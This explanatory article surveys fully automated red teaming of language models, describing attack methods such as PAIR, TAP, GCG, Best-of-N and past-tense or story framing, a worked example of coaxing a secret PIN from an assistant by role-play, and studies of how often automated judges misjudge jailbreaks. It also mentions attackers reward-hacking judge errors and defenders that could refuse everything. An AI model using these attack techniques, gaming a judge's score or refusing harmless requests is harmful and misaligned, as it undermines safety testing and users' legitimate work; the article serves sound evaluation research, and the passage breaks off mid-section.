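# Failure modes of fully automated red teaming, where language models attack and judge each other

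## How does a fully automated red-teaming pipeline work?

Red teaming is attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before a hostile user does. When the system is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, the red team writes inputs that might make the model misbehave. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates two common kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model wrongly obeys it.

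People first did red teaming by hand, and many still do. Their time is expensive, which limits how many attacks they can write and how much of a model's behaviour they can test. In fully automated red teaming, one language model writes the attacks, a second responds to them and a third decides whether they worked. Such a pipeline can run hundreds of thousands of attacks, but nobody is there to notice when one of the models makes a mistake.

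The design dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which a model called Gopher wrote half a million questions that could open a conversation. A chatbot that also ran on Gopher answered each question, and a classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies (18,444) as offensive. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher with extra training, so one model family wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers. The paper warns that if a classifier raises false alarms, the replies it flags should only be treated as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. It also warns that overlooking harmful replies is worse, because whole kinds of failure then go unseen.

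### The four roles and one full cycle

Later pipelines usually start with a fourth role, a goal generator, which writes down what an attack should achieve and what would count as success. The attacker turns that goal into an input. The target is the model or system under attack, including any filters around it. The judge compares the target's response with the goal and returns a verdict or a score. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which tests the filters around financial chatbots.

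One model can fill several of these roles. The judge can be a few lines of code instead of a language model when success means that a known string appears in the response.

As a harmless example of the cycle, suppose the target is a help-desk assistant whose instructions contain the PIN 4071 and an order never to reveal it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) included keeping a PIN secret among the tasks they used to train OpenAI's current automated attacker. The goal generator writes the goal, "get the assistant to disclose its PIN", and the criterion for success, which is that a reader can recover the four digits from the reply. The attacker first asks for the PIN directly. The target declines, and the judge gives the exchange 1 out of 10.

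The attacker now receives the attack, the response and the score, and writes a second version in which it poses as an administrator. The target refuses again but reveals that the PIN starts with an even digit, and the judge scores the response 3. The third version presents the request as a form to complete. The target's reply contains the PIN, 4071, so the judge scores it 10 and the cycle stops.

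Even in this example, the judge can produce false positives and false negatives. A judge that looks for any four-digit number would have counted a success if the target had made up a PIN, such as 1234. One that searches for the string "4071" would have missed the real PIN if the target had spelled out the digits as words. Real goals are much harder to score because the judge has to decide whether a page of text is harmful, whether it would work and whether it is what the attacker asked for.

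### Attackers that rewrite or search

The simplest attacker is a language model given instructions but no special training. The best-known example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). Its instructions come in three versions, which steer the attacker towards logical appeals, claims of authority or role-play. In each round, the attacker writes a short assessment of how its last attempt could improve, followed by a new prompt. The target sees only the new prompt, not earlier ones. If the judge finds no jailbreak, PAIR adds the prompt, response and score to the history that the attacker reads before its next try. By default, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 queries per goal.

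Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the single chain of rewrites into a tree. Their method, TAP, repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt (four, in the paper's experiments).
2. An evaluator model deletes variations that no longer ask for what the goal asks for.
3. The remaining prompts go to the target, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak, and it ends the search.
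4. If there is no 10, the ten highest-scoring prompts survive into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

TAP becomes PAIR when it generates one variation per prompt and deletes no prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the effect of each addition, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of 50 harmful requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries. They explain this last drop by noting that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out prompts that still pursue the goal, which implies that off-topic prompts can score at least as well as those on topic.

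Both methods are still used against much stronger targets. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran a smaller version of TAP on 7,826 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of them against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, usually within the first one or two refinements.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

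A prompted attacker starts over with each new goal. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so tactics that worked on one goal carry over to others.

The objective is short. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, set it out in roughly this form. Let y be an attack, z the target's response to it, and J(y, z) the judge's score for the pair, between 0 and 1. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same attack can draw different responses, and the worth of an attack is its average score over them:

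R(y) = E[J(y, z)], averaged over the target's responses z to the attack y

Training adjusts the attacker to

maximise E[R(y)], averaged over the attacks y that the attacker writes

These two lines include the judge's score but not the true harmfulness of the response. They also leave out variety, so an attacker can do very well by writing one high-scoring attack again and again, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse. Perez and colleagues had already added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. At the weakest penalty they tried, their attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

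How does a score become a change in the attacker? In the bank's pipeline, each round takes four goals and has the attacker write twelve attacks for each. The judge gives every response a compliance score c, where 1 means that the target fully kept to its policy, and the reward is r = 1 − c. The trainer then compares each attack only with others for the same goal:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.1)

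For example, a group of four attacks might receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.29, so the last attack has an advantage of about +1.7 and the first two about −0.7 each. The update makes text like the last attack more probable and text like the others less probable. After 50 rounds, the attacker's outputs have changed considerably. The trainer uses only the attacks and their rewards, without querying the target or the judge, so if the 0.8 was a false positive, the update strengthens that attack as much as it would a real success.

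Models can also write the goals and the scoring rules. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) starts with a goal in plain language. A large model expands it into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for recognising success. A small attacker model then trains against a target while a judge applies the rubric. The attacker's reward is low for output that contains no readable attack, slightly higher for a readable attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds. In one version of the experiment, the target also judged its own responses.

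### Self-play

An attacker trained against a fixed target learns that target's weaknesses, and its attacks stop working once developers patch those weaknesses. Self-play trains the attacker and the target (now called the defender) together, so the attacker has to find new attacks as the defender learns to resist the old ones.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round begins with a seed request, which is either harmful or a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. The model rewrites the seed as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Classifiers then check whether the request was harmful and whether the response was harmful or a refusal. The attacker scores when the defender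 produces something harmful or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

In its basic form this is a zero-sum game. A reward model gives each exchange a score r(y, z) between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[r(y, z)]

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a bare refusal scores exactly zero, and they acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The more important limit for a pipeline with no person in it is that the scores come from the reward model, so a harmful response that it wrongly scores at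 zero or above still counts as safe.

### Steering the search and grading the results

In all of these designs, a judge's score can steer the attack while it runs. It can determine when PAIR stops, which prompts TAP keeps, or the reward in training. A judge used this way is an in-loop scorer. A score can also grade the finished results, and the judge that produces it is the final judge. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles for their main results, then had people label the responses as a check.

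Franco used a fast scorer to steer each attack and five other models to later re-examine everything it had flagged. An attack counted only if at least four of the five confirmed it. The share of flagged attacks that were confirmed ranged from 15.5% for PAIR against Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for TAP against Fable 5.1, so the in-loop score can be nearly right in one campaign and badly inflated in another. Because the five models reviewed only flagged attacks, they could remove false positives but could not recover real jailbreaks that the scorer had missed.

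*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge that a study actually uses from the "oracle" criteria that researchers would ideally apply, meaning the verdict an expert would reach using a precise definition of harm. Conclusions about safety concern the oracle verdicts, but a study only has data from the judge it used, even if that is a separate final judge.

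### Attack success rate, precision and recall

The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), which can be calculated per attempt or per request. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The per-request rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Wallace and colleagues report the per-request rate when they measure how success grows with the number of queries, while Franco reports the per-attempt rate.

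The per-attempt and per-request ASR can differ widely. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of the requests. The ASR is 5% per attempt and 20% per request. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the expected per-request ASR would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The actual figure is lower because successes tend to cluster on the easier requests. The per-attempt ASR also depends on what counts as an attempt. For TAP, Franco counts a whole tree search as one.

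Either way, the ASR counts what the judge calls a success. Two further numbers describe how far to trust it. Precision is the share of judge-declared successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge catches. Chao and colleagues provide the material for a worked example. Three expert annotators labelled 100 responses, and the researchers compared several candidate judges with the majority vote. They published percentages, and a split of 43 jailbreaks and 57 other responses reproduces all of them. For two of the candidates, GPT-4 and the open-source safety classifier Llama Guard, the counts work out as follows:

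| Judge and verdict | Really a jailbreak | Really not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: success | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-4: failure | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Llama Guard: success | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| Llama Guard: failure | 20 | 53 | 73 |

GPT-4 has a precision of 40/49, or 82%, and a recall of 40/43, or 93%. Llama Guard has a precision of 23/27, or 85%, and a recall of 23/43, or 53%. The attack success rate on the same hundred responses is therefore 49% when judged by GPT-4 and 27% when judged by Llama Guard, compared with 43% when judged by the annotators. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, partly because anyone can rerun it and partly because they preferred missing real jailbreaks to counting harmless text as harmful.

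Precision also depends on how often attacks really work. If only 20 of 1,000 responses were jailbreaks, GPT-4 with the same error rates would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 155 of the other 980, so its precision would fall to roughly 11%. This is a problem for red teaming because the most robust target models now give way only a few percent of the time.

### Where failures enter the cycle

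Failures can begin with the choice of goal. If the success criterion is vague, the judge has to guess what counts as success. Liu, Kemik and colleagues point out that a goal generator that responds to past successes can also return to a goal whose only successes were judging errors.

At the attack step, the attacker can omit content that the test depends on. One task in the bank's pipeline requires it to plant a particular piece of personal information for a detector to find. If the attack omits that information, the detector finds nothing, and the result looks like a successful evasion. Technical faults can also occur at the response step, such as a filter that is offline and so blocks nothing. The bank's pipeline scores an empty response or an unreadable judge output as full compliance, then drops it before training.

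The judge can misread a reply, and it may be biased if it shares a model family with the attacker or the target. It may also count a bad reply as a success when the reply doesn't meet the attacker's goal. In an illustration from the same paper, the goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake, and the judge records a success for a reply that gives out somebody's email address and phone number but contains no recipe.

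The effect of a judge's error depends on the pipeline's design. In PAIR and TAP, a false positive ends the search, so the pipeline returns a failed attack and stops looking for one that works. A false negative leads the attacker to abandon a working attack it had already found. In reinforcement learning and self-play, training builds the error into the weights. An attacker repeatedly rewarded for a judge's mistake will produce more of whatever caused it, which is reward hacking. Mode collapse also begins at this step. Error can also enter at the final stage, when results are counted, if a per-attempt rate from one study is compared with a per-request rate from another.

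## How often is the judge wrong about whether an attack succeeded?

Published estimates of the judge's error rate range from a few percent to nearly half. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96 of 100 responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges of adversarial attacks do only slightly better than chance. Much of the difference comes from which responses the judges graded.

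### How the "Coin Flip" audit worked

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in the test set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests sorted by type of harm. They put these to four models that anyone can download: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B and a version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters. They attacked each model in five ways:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, many times over.
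- GCG adds a string of tokens (the word fragments that models read) to the request and keeps swapping tokens to make the target more likely to begin by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.
- Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 copies of the request with random changes to the characters, then picks the response that a judge rates as most likely to be harmful.
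- PAIR has a language model rewrite the request after each failure.

These attacks produced far more responses than people could label, and the great majority were harmless. The researchers therefore ran every response through a separate judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and kept only those it scored above 0.5 out of 1 for harmfulness. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses. The researchers labelled 2,370, and workers on the data-labelling platform Labelbox labelled the other 4,272.

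The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Anything labelled 3 or higher counted as harmful, including partial answers with heavy caveats, which were labelled 3. Labellers judged whether the target was trying to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, agreement on harmful versus harmless was 95%.

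Four other judges then graded the same responses: Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of attack and target, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

### Accuracy close to chance

Many of the judges did little better than that. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct prompting and 58% of the larger Gemma's. The four judges averaged 57% accuracy, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 53%.

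The researchers attribute the judges' errors to distribution shift, which means that a judge grades material unlike what it was tested on. Attack shift happens when an attack distorts the target's output, for example into garbled text unlike the harmful responses the judge learned from. Model shift happens when a judge tested on one model's writing grades another's. Data shift happens when the subject matter changes, for example from explicit violence to subtle propaganda, which may be harder to recognise.

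How hard an attack's responses are to judge also depends on the target model. Direct prompting produced some of the hardest responses to judge when the target was Llama-3.1-8B, but considerably easier ones when it was the larger Gemma. A judge's error rate for an attack on one target therefore can't be assumed to hold for other targets.

Accuracy also varied greatly with the request. The judges averaged 70% accuracy on the 41 of 100 requests whose responses they graded most accurately. The researchers chose those 41 based on these same results, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on a fresh set of responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also reports that disagreement between judges varies with the kind of harm.

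A judge that gives scores might do badly only because its cut-off for calling a response harmful is in the wrong place. To test this, the researchers calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a single cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

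For example, suppose a judge gives three harmful responses scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a harmful response with a harmless one. The harmful response has the higher score in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Moving the cut-off doesn't affect these comparisons, so the AUROC stays the same.

On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE attacks to 0.64 for GCG attacks. Even at 0.64, it ranked a harmful response above a harmless one in fewer than two out of three pairs, so no cut-off would have made it reliable on these responses. Responses from the larger Qwen-3-32B tended to be easier to judge.

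### Judges that are wrong together

If judges made unrelated mistakes, agreement between them would be good evidence that they were right. The researchers measured agreement with a concordance score. Let p be the share of judges that call a response harmful. The score is

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the vote, which measures how evenly the votes split. With four judges, 1 − H is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.19 for a three-to-one vote and 0 for a tie.

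For several of the 100 requests, the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels even though the average score was close to 1. The judges also tended to make errors on the same responses. One judge had an overall accuracy of 54%, but it was right about only 17% of the responses that the other three judges all got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, its accuracy on these responses would have stayed near 54%. The same responses evidently mislead different judges, which limits how many errors a panel of them can correct.

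### Effects on the attack success rate

The researchers estimated how many reported successes were real by multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. This can change which attack looks best. An attack with a reported ASR of 80% and a precision of 30% has a corrected ASR of 24%, while an attack with a reported ASR of 60% and a precision of 50% has a higher corrected ASR of 30%.

In one comparison with GCG and direct prompting, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate, but the lowest after correction for judge error. Best-of-N generates thousands of responses to each request, so the judge has thousands of chances to produce a false positive. This is a single comparison, and the correction is rough because it applies a per-response error rate to a per-request success rate. A request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real jailbreak than a request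 with one, so the researchers recommend collecting several.

Human ratings of how harmful the responses were stayed largely flat as an attack went on, and the responses did not become easier for judges to classify. The attacks may have been exploiting quirks of the scoring. The explanation favoured in the paper's appendix is that these attacks mainly overcome refusal and do little to make the resulting content more harmful. The selection of responses also matters, because people saw only those that StrongREJECT had flagged. Even the early responses therefore contained few refusals, so the ratings would have stayed flat even if an attack got past refusal more and more often.

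### How far the headline carries

The same selection affects the main result. StrongREJECT had removed the responses it rated safe, so the four judges got no credit for recognising obvious refusals. They had to separate StrongREJECT's correct verdicts from its mistakes, which is much harder than grading everything an attack produces.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which responses a study includes. Suppose an attack draws 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 are ambiguous, with half of the ambiguous ones harmful. A judge that gets 99% of the refusals right and guesses on the rest will be right about 941 times. It will also flag about 59 responses, of which only 25 are harmful. The same judge would agree with people 94% of the time in a study of all 1,000 responses, but only 50% of the time in a study of the ambiguous ones.

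The audit examined only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it does not show that judges are wrong about half of all responses. Its result is still serious for red teaming, because the ASR counts flagged responses. The audit does not measure recall over a whole attack, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) also appears to misreport the percentages for its labels. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are probably right and the percentages reversed, because the paper also says that the number of labels falls as the scores rise from 1 to 5. The abstract on the conference page gives the same total but not the split.

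Only 22% of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT counted as successful attacks were harmful, so almost four in five were false positives. This figure should not be applied to other pipelines, because the researchers chose how many responses to label from each attack, and one of those attacks takes up to 10,000 samples per request.

PAIR is the only one of the five attacks in which a language model writes the inputs. The others repeat the request, scramble its characters or search for strings of tokens, and some of the garbled responses that judges misclassify may be specific to those methods. The paper also lists PAIR among the attacks that do not use judge feedback, although PAIR normally refines its prompts using a judge's scores. The audit is therefore better evidence about how judges handle adversarial text in general than about pipelines in which one model attacks and another judges.

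The models' age and size also limit these findings. The targets had at most 32 billion parameters, and HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2, which was released in 2023. None of the four judges was a general-purpose frontier model.

### Studies that find closer agreement with people

Other researchers have tested some of the same judges and found them much more accurate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. Mu ran five of the methods on the same general-purpose language model, so differences in their results come from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, has its own model.

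The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses, including refusals, from four target models under five attacks. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of them and StrongREJECT's written rubric on 89.5%. JADES was the most accurate, at 92.3%. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the response answers each one and adds up the scores.

The second set, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals. People had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, was right about 85.5% of this set. That sounds good until one notices that a judge which called every attack a failure would have scored 78%. Mu's figures work out as follows for the two methods:

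| Method | Flagged | Flagged and really a jailbreak | Jailbreaks missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 6 | 87% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 18 | 65% |

JailbreakBench's false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. It reports an attack success rate of 26%, close to the true figure of 22%, but more than a third of the responses it counts as successes are false positives. This makes those responses a poor basis for repairing a model.

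The team that created JADES also created JailbreakQR, and the team that created JailMeter, another of the six methods, also created JailMeter-Eva. A judge may do well on its own team's dataset because both reflect the same idea of what counts as a jailbreak. However, JADES ranked first on both datasets, and this advantage cannot explain its result on JailMeter-Eva.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *TRAP*, compared nine judges with the majority vote of three people who had not seen the automated verdicts. The people called 45.8% of the responses jailbreaks. The paper gives the share that each judge flagged and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on jailbreaks and its accuracy on everything else. Those two numbers are enough to work out recall and precision:

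| Judge | Share flagged | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 0.92 | 89% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier | 41.7% | 0.92 | 87% | 96% |
| PAIR's judge, run on GPT-4 | 34.2% | 0.82 | 69% | 93% |
| TRAP's in-loop scorer | 32.5% | 0.74 | 58% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.3% | 0.73 | 98% | 61% |
| Refusal-keyword rule | 79.2% | 0.64 | 95% | 55% |

GPT-5.2 had an advantage because it used the same definition of a jailbreak as the human annotators, but HarmBench's classifier did equally well without that definition. The in-loop scorer, which combines GPT-4o mini with fixed rules, missed about two in five jailbreaks.

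The table leaves out TAP's judge, which uses the same model and scoring instructions as PAIR's. On the same responses, PAIR's judge flagged 34.2% and TAP's flagged 29.2%. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh attribute this difference to randomness in the model's output, so a difference of five percentage points between two attacks could come from the judge's randomness alone.

### Why agreement figures can mislead

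The GPT-4 result from the start of this section looks even better once chance is taken into account. Researchers often do this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

People had labelled 49 of the 100 responses as harmful and 51 as harmless, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.92. The three annotators also agreed with one another almost perfectly. According to the paper, this indicates that the responses were clear-cut. If so, the judge may be less accurate on harder material.

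*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that an automated judge agreed with human experts on 86.7% of 270 responses, with a precision of 94.4%. It also reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses (10 false positives and 26 false negatives). The false positive rate is usually the share of harmless responses judged harmful, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful responses judged harmless. Calculated that way, both rates are about 13%, so the judge missed roughly one violation in seven or eight.

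HarmBench's classifier was right 88% of the time in Mu's test but did no better than a coin toss in the "Coin Flip" audit. A more likely reason than the audit's exclusion of refusals is that every harmless response in it had already been wrongly marked harmful by one judge. Since judges tend to make the same mistakes, this is close to selecting the responses that the others would get wrong. Leaving out refusals does not seem to be enough to explain the gap, because Mu's second set also leaves them out and the best methods were still more than 90% accurate.

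The standards also differ. According to Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, HarmBench's classifier is designed to ignore vague or very short compliance, and their annotators counted a response as a jailbreak only if it gave the harmful content in usable form. The audit's labellers counted partial answers with heavy caveats as harmful. Some of the audit's "errors" may therefore be cases where the classifier correctly applied a stricter rule.

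These studies suggest that a good judge is wrong about roughly one response in ten on an ordinary mixture of refusals and jailbreaks. Among responses that a weaker judge has already flagged, the good judge may be wrong nearly half the time. An automated pipeline that searches for high scores produces more and more of these flagged responses.

### Tone and style

Some errors come from judges reacting to how a response sounds. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested language models that compare responses for safety and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently harder to sway. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a response could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points.

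A target can apologise and still supply the harmful material, or agree enthusiastically and supply nothing, so its tone is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Judges the Judges?* that safety filters may misjudge responses that combine a refusal with unsafe help. In an automated pipeline, a target trained to sound apologetic could therefore appear safer than it is.

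The crudest judges check only for stock refusal phrases and count everything else as a success. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model was asked for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent, but it warned parents about the danger instead. Such a rule scored the warning as a jailbreak because it contained no recognised refusal phrase. A similar rule had the lowest precision in Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's table.

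### Safety filters used as judges

Llama Guard and similar safety filters are designed to detect text in prohibited categories so that a chatbot can block it, not to check whether an attacker got what it asked for. A response can discuss a dangerous subject or repeat a harmful request without giving any help.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, decided against using a filter as their judge because, when an attack disguised a request as code, the filter reacted to harmful intent echoed in the exchange even if the target had produced nothing harmful. They chose GPT-5 mini with HarmBench's instructions instead. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 40 percentage points. The filter's rate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected it. GPT-5 mini's agreement with their own labels was also imperfect,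 with a kappa of 0.68.

Llama Guard 4's results in Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's table fit this account. It caught nearly every jailbreak but flagged about half of the responses that people judged to be failed jailbreaks. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reports that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The study's GPT-based judge had far fewer false positives but agreed less with people overall.

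Filters can also be too lenient. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, an earlier version of Llama Guard missed 20 of 43 jailbreaks. Whether a filter is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on its version and the responses it grades.

Disguised text can also cause a judge to miss harm. Yang and colleagues tested seven safety judges on Chinese responses from four targets, using 538 plain questions and 8,877 altered versions of them. No judge had both the highest recall and the fewest false positives on the altered questions. Acrostics, in which chosen characters spell out a hidden message, reduced recall for all seven. A group of models produced most of the reference labels and human experts audited samples, so this study is weaker evidence about absolute error rates than studies in which humans labeled every response.

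### Small judges that overlook successful attacks

The "Coin Flip" audit is mainly about false positives, but some popular judges make the opposite mistake and miss attacks that succeeded. Researchers often use small general-purpose models as judges because they are free to run and do not change without warning. Bin Safi (2026) tested whether these models are reliable judges in *The Missing Compliance Class*.

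Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack, collected 900 responses from each of two targets, and had eight judge models label each response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Among the responses from Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B labeled none as compliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference judge, labeled 128 as compliance, and Claude Opus 5 labeled 179.

Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the responses. Most of the responses were refusals, so a judge that called everything a refusal would have agreed on about 72%. Kappa, which adjusts for this, was only 0.45. A researcher who checked only raw agreement could have concluded that the judge was adequate and the target completely safe.

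Small models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral made the same kind of error, usually by labelling compliance as evasion. Bin Safi suggests that the framing of the attacks caused this. The judges' instructions described evasion as retreating into fiction, role play, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail, and several of the attacks asked for harmful material in the form of a story or a historical account. The small judges appear to have classified responses by their form and missed the harmful content. One type of attack put the request in the past tense. The reference judge found that Gemma-3-12B complied with it in 63 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B, as a judge, labelled none of them as compliance.

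Bin Safi did not test this explanation by changing the instructions, and the judges could reply with only one word. Small models trained specifically as judges may do much better, as HarmBench's classifier does. The small judges may also have missed even more than the comparison with the reference judge suggests, because in a small human-labelled sample from the same target, people found compliance in an estimated 28.2% of responses and the reference judge found it in 14.9%.

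This failure is easy to spot from the number of responses the judge puts in each category. If a judge labels 180 responses "evasion" and none "compliance", as Llama-3.1-8B did, someone should read a few of the 180. A pipeline that reports only one success rate leaves out these counts.

Davis and colleagues found a similar weakness with a simpler question. They asked three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters whether a response complied with the request, yes or no, and compared the answers with human labels. They also tested a method of their own, the semantic reconstruction game. In this method, a model sees only the response and works out what request it would answer. It then compares that request with several decoys to see which is closer to the original, and can also choose neither. The average errors across the three models were:

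| Type of response | Yes-or-no judge | Reconstruction game |
|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | 14% | 0% |
| Refusal specific to the request | 8% | 1% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 9% | 1% |
| Incoherent | 0% | 7% |
| Incomplete but compliant | 58% | 52% |
| Substantive and compliant | 62% | 43% |

The yes-or-no judge's figures are the shares of responses it got wrong. The game's figures are the average distance between its score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the human label. Both methods are good at recognising failed attacks but poor at recognising successful ones. The game almost never mistakes a refusal for a jailbreak, but it misses many real jailbreaks because the response does not always contain enough information to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues warn against using the game alone to certify that a model is safe.

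The choice of judge can also affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. Davis and colleagues ran I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, against Qwen2-7B with each of the three yes-or-no judges. The ASR was 6% with Qwen 3.5, 10% with Ministral 3 and 88% with Gemma 4. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the gap reflects different responses as well as different verdicts. When the reconstruction game replaced the yes-or-no question, the rates were 48%, 36% and 42%, respectively.

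## Do judges favour models from their own family?

A judge may be more lenient towards models from its own family. Many researchers worry about this, and some accept a less accurate judge to avoid it. *Say It Differently* (2025), which tested how writing style affects jailbreaks, compared two judges with human labels. Qwen2.5-72B matched the labels better, but the study used GPT-4.1 because the main targets included Qwen models of several sizes. GPT-4.1 was not fully independent either, since a smaller GPT-4 model also produced responses for the study.

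Whether this was a good trade depends on how strong the favouritism is. That is hard to measure because three tendencies can look alike in the scores. Strictness means that a judge marks responses down, whoever wrote them. Self-preference means that it favours its own text, and family preference means that it favours text from other models in its family.

A judge that overrates its own output may simply be lenient with everyone. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore divides a judge's rate of overrating itself by its rate of overrating unrelated models, so a uniformly lenient judge gets a ratio of 1. Strictness can also hide favouritism. In the Chinese conversations of *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional support from chatbots, GPT-5.1 scored OpenAI's models only 0.016 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored models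 unrelated to any of the judges 0.263 points lower. Relative to its usual strictness, it favoured its own family by 0.279 points. This preference was still 0.263 points after the researchers removed the conversations with GPT-5.1 itself, so the judge also favoured other OpenAI models.

### What each overlap could do to the success rate

If a judge is lenient towards a related target, it misses some jailbreaks. The measured attack success rate is then too low, and the target looks safer than it is.

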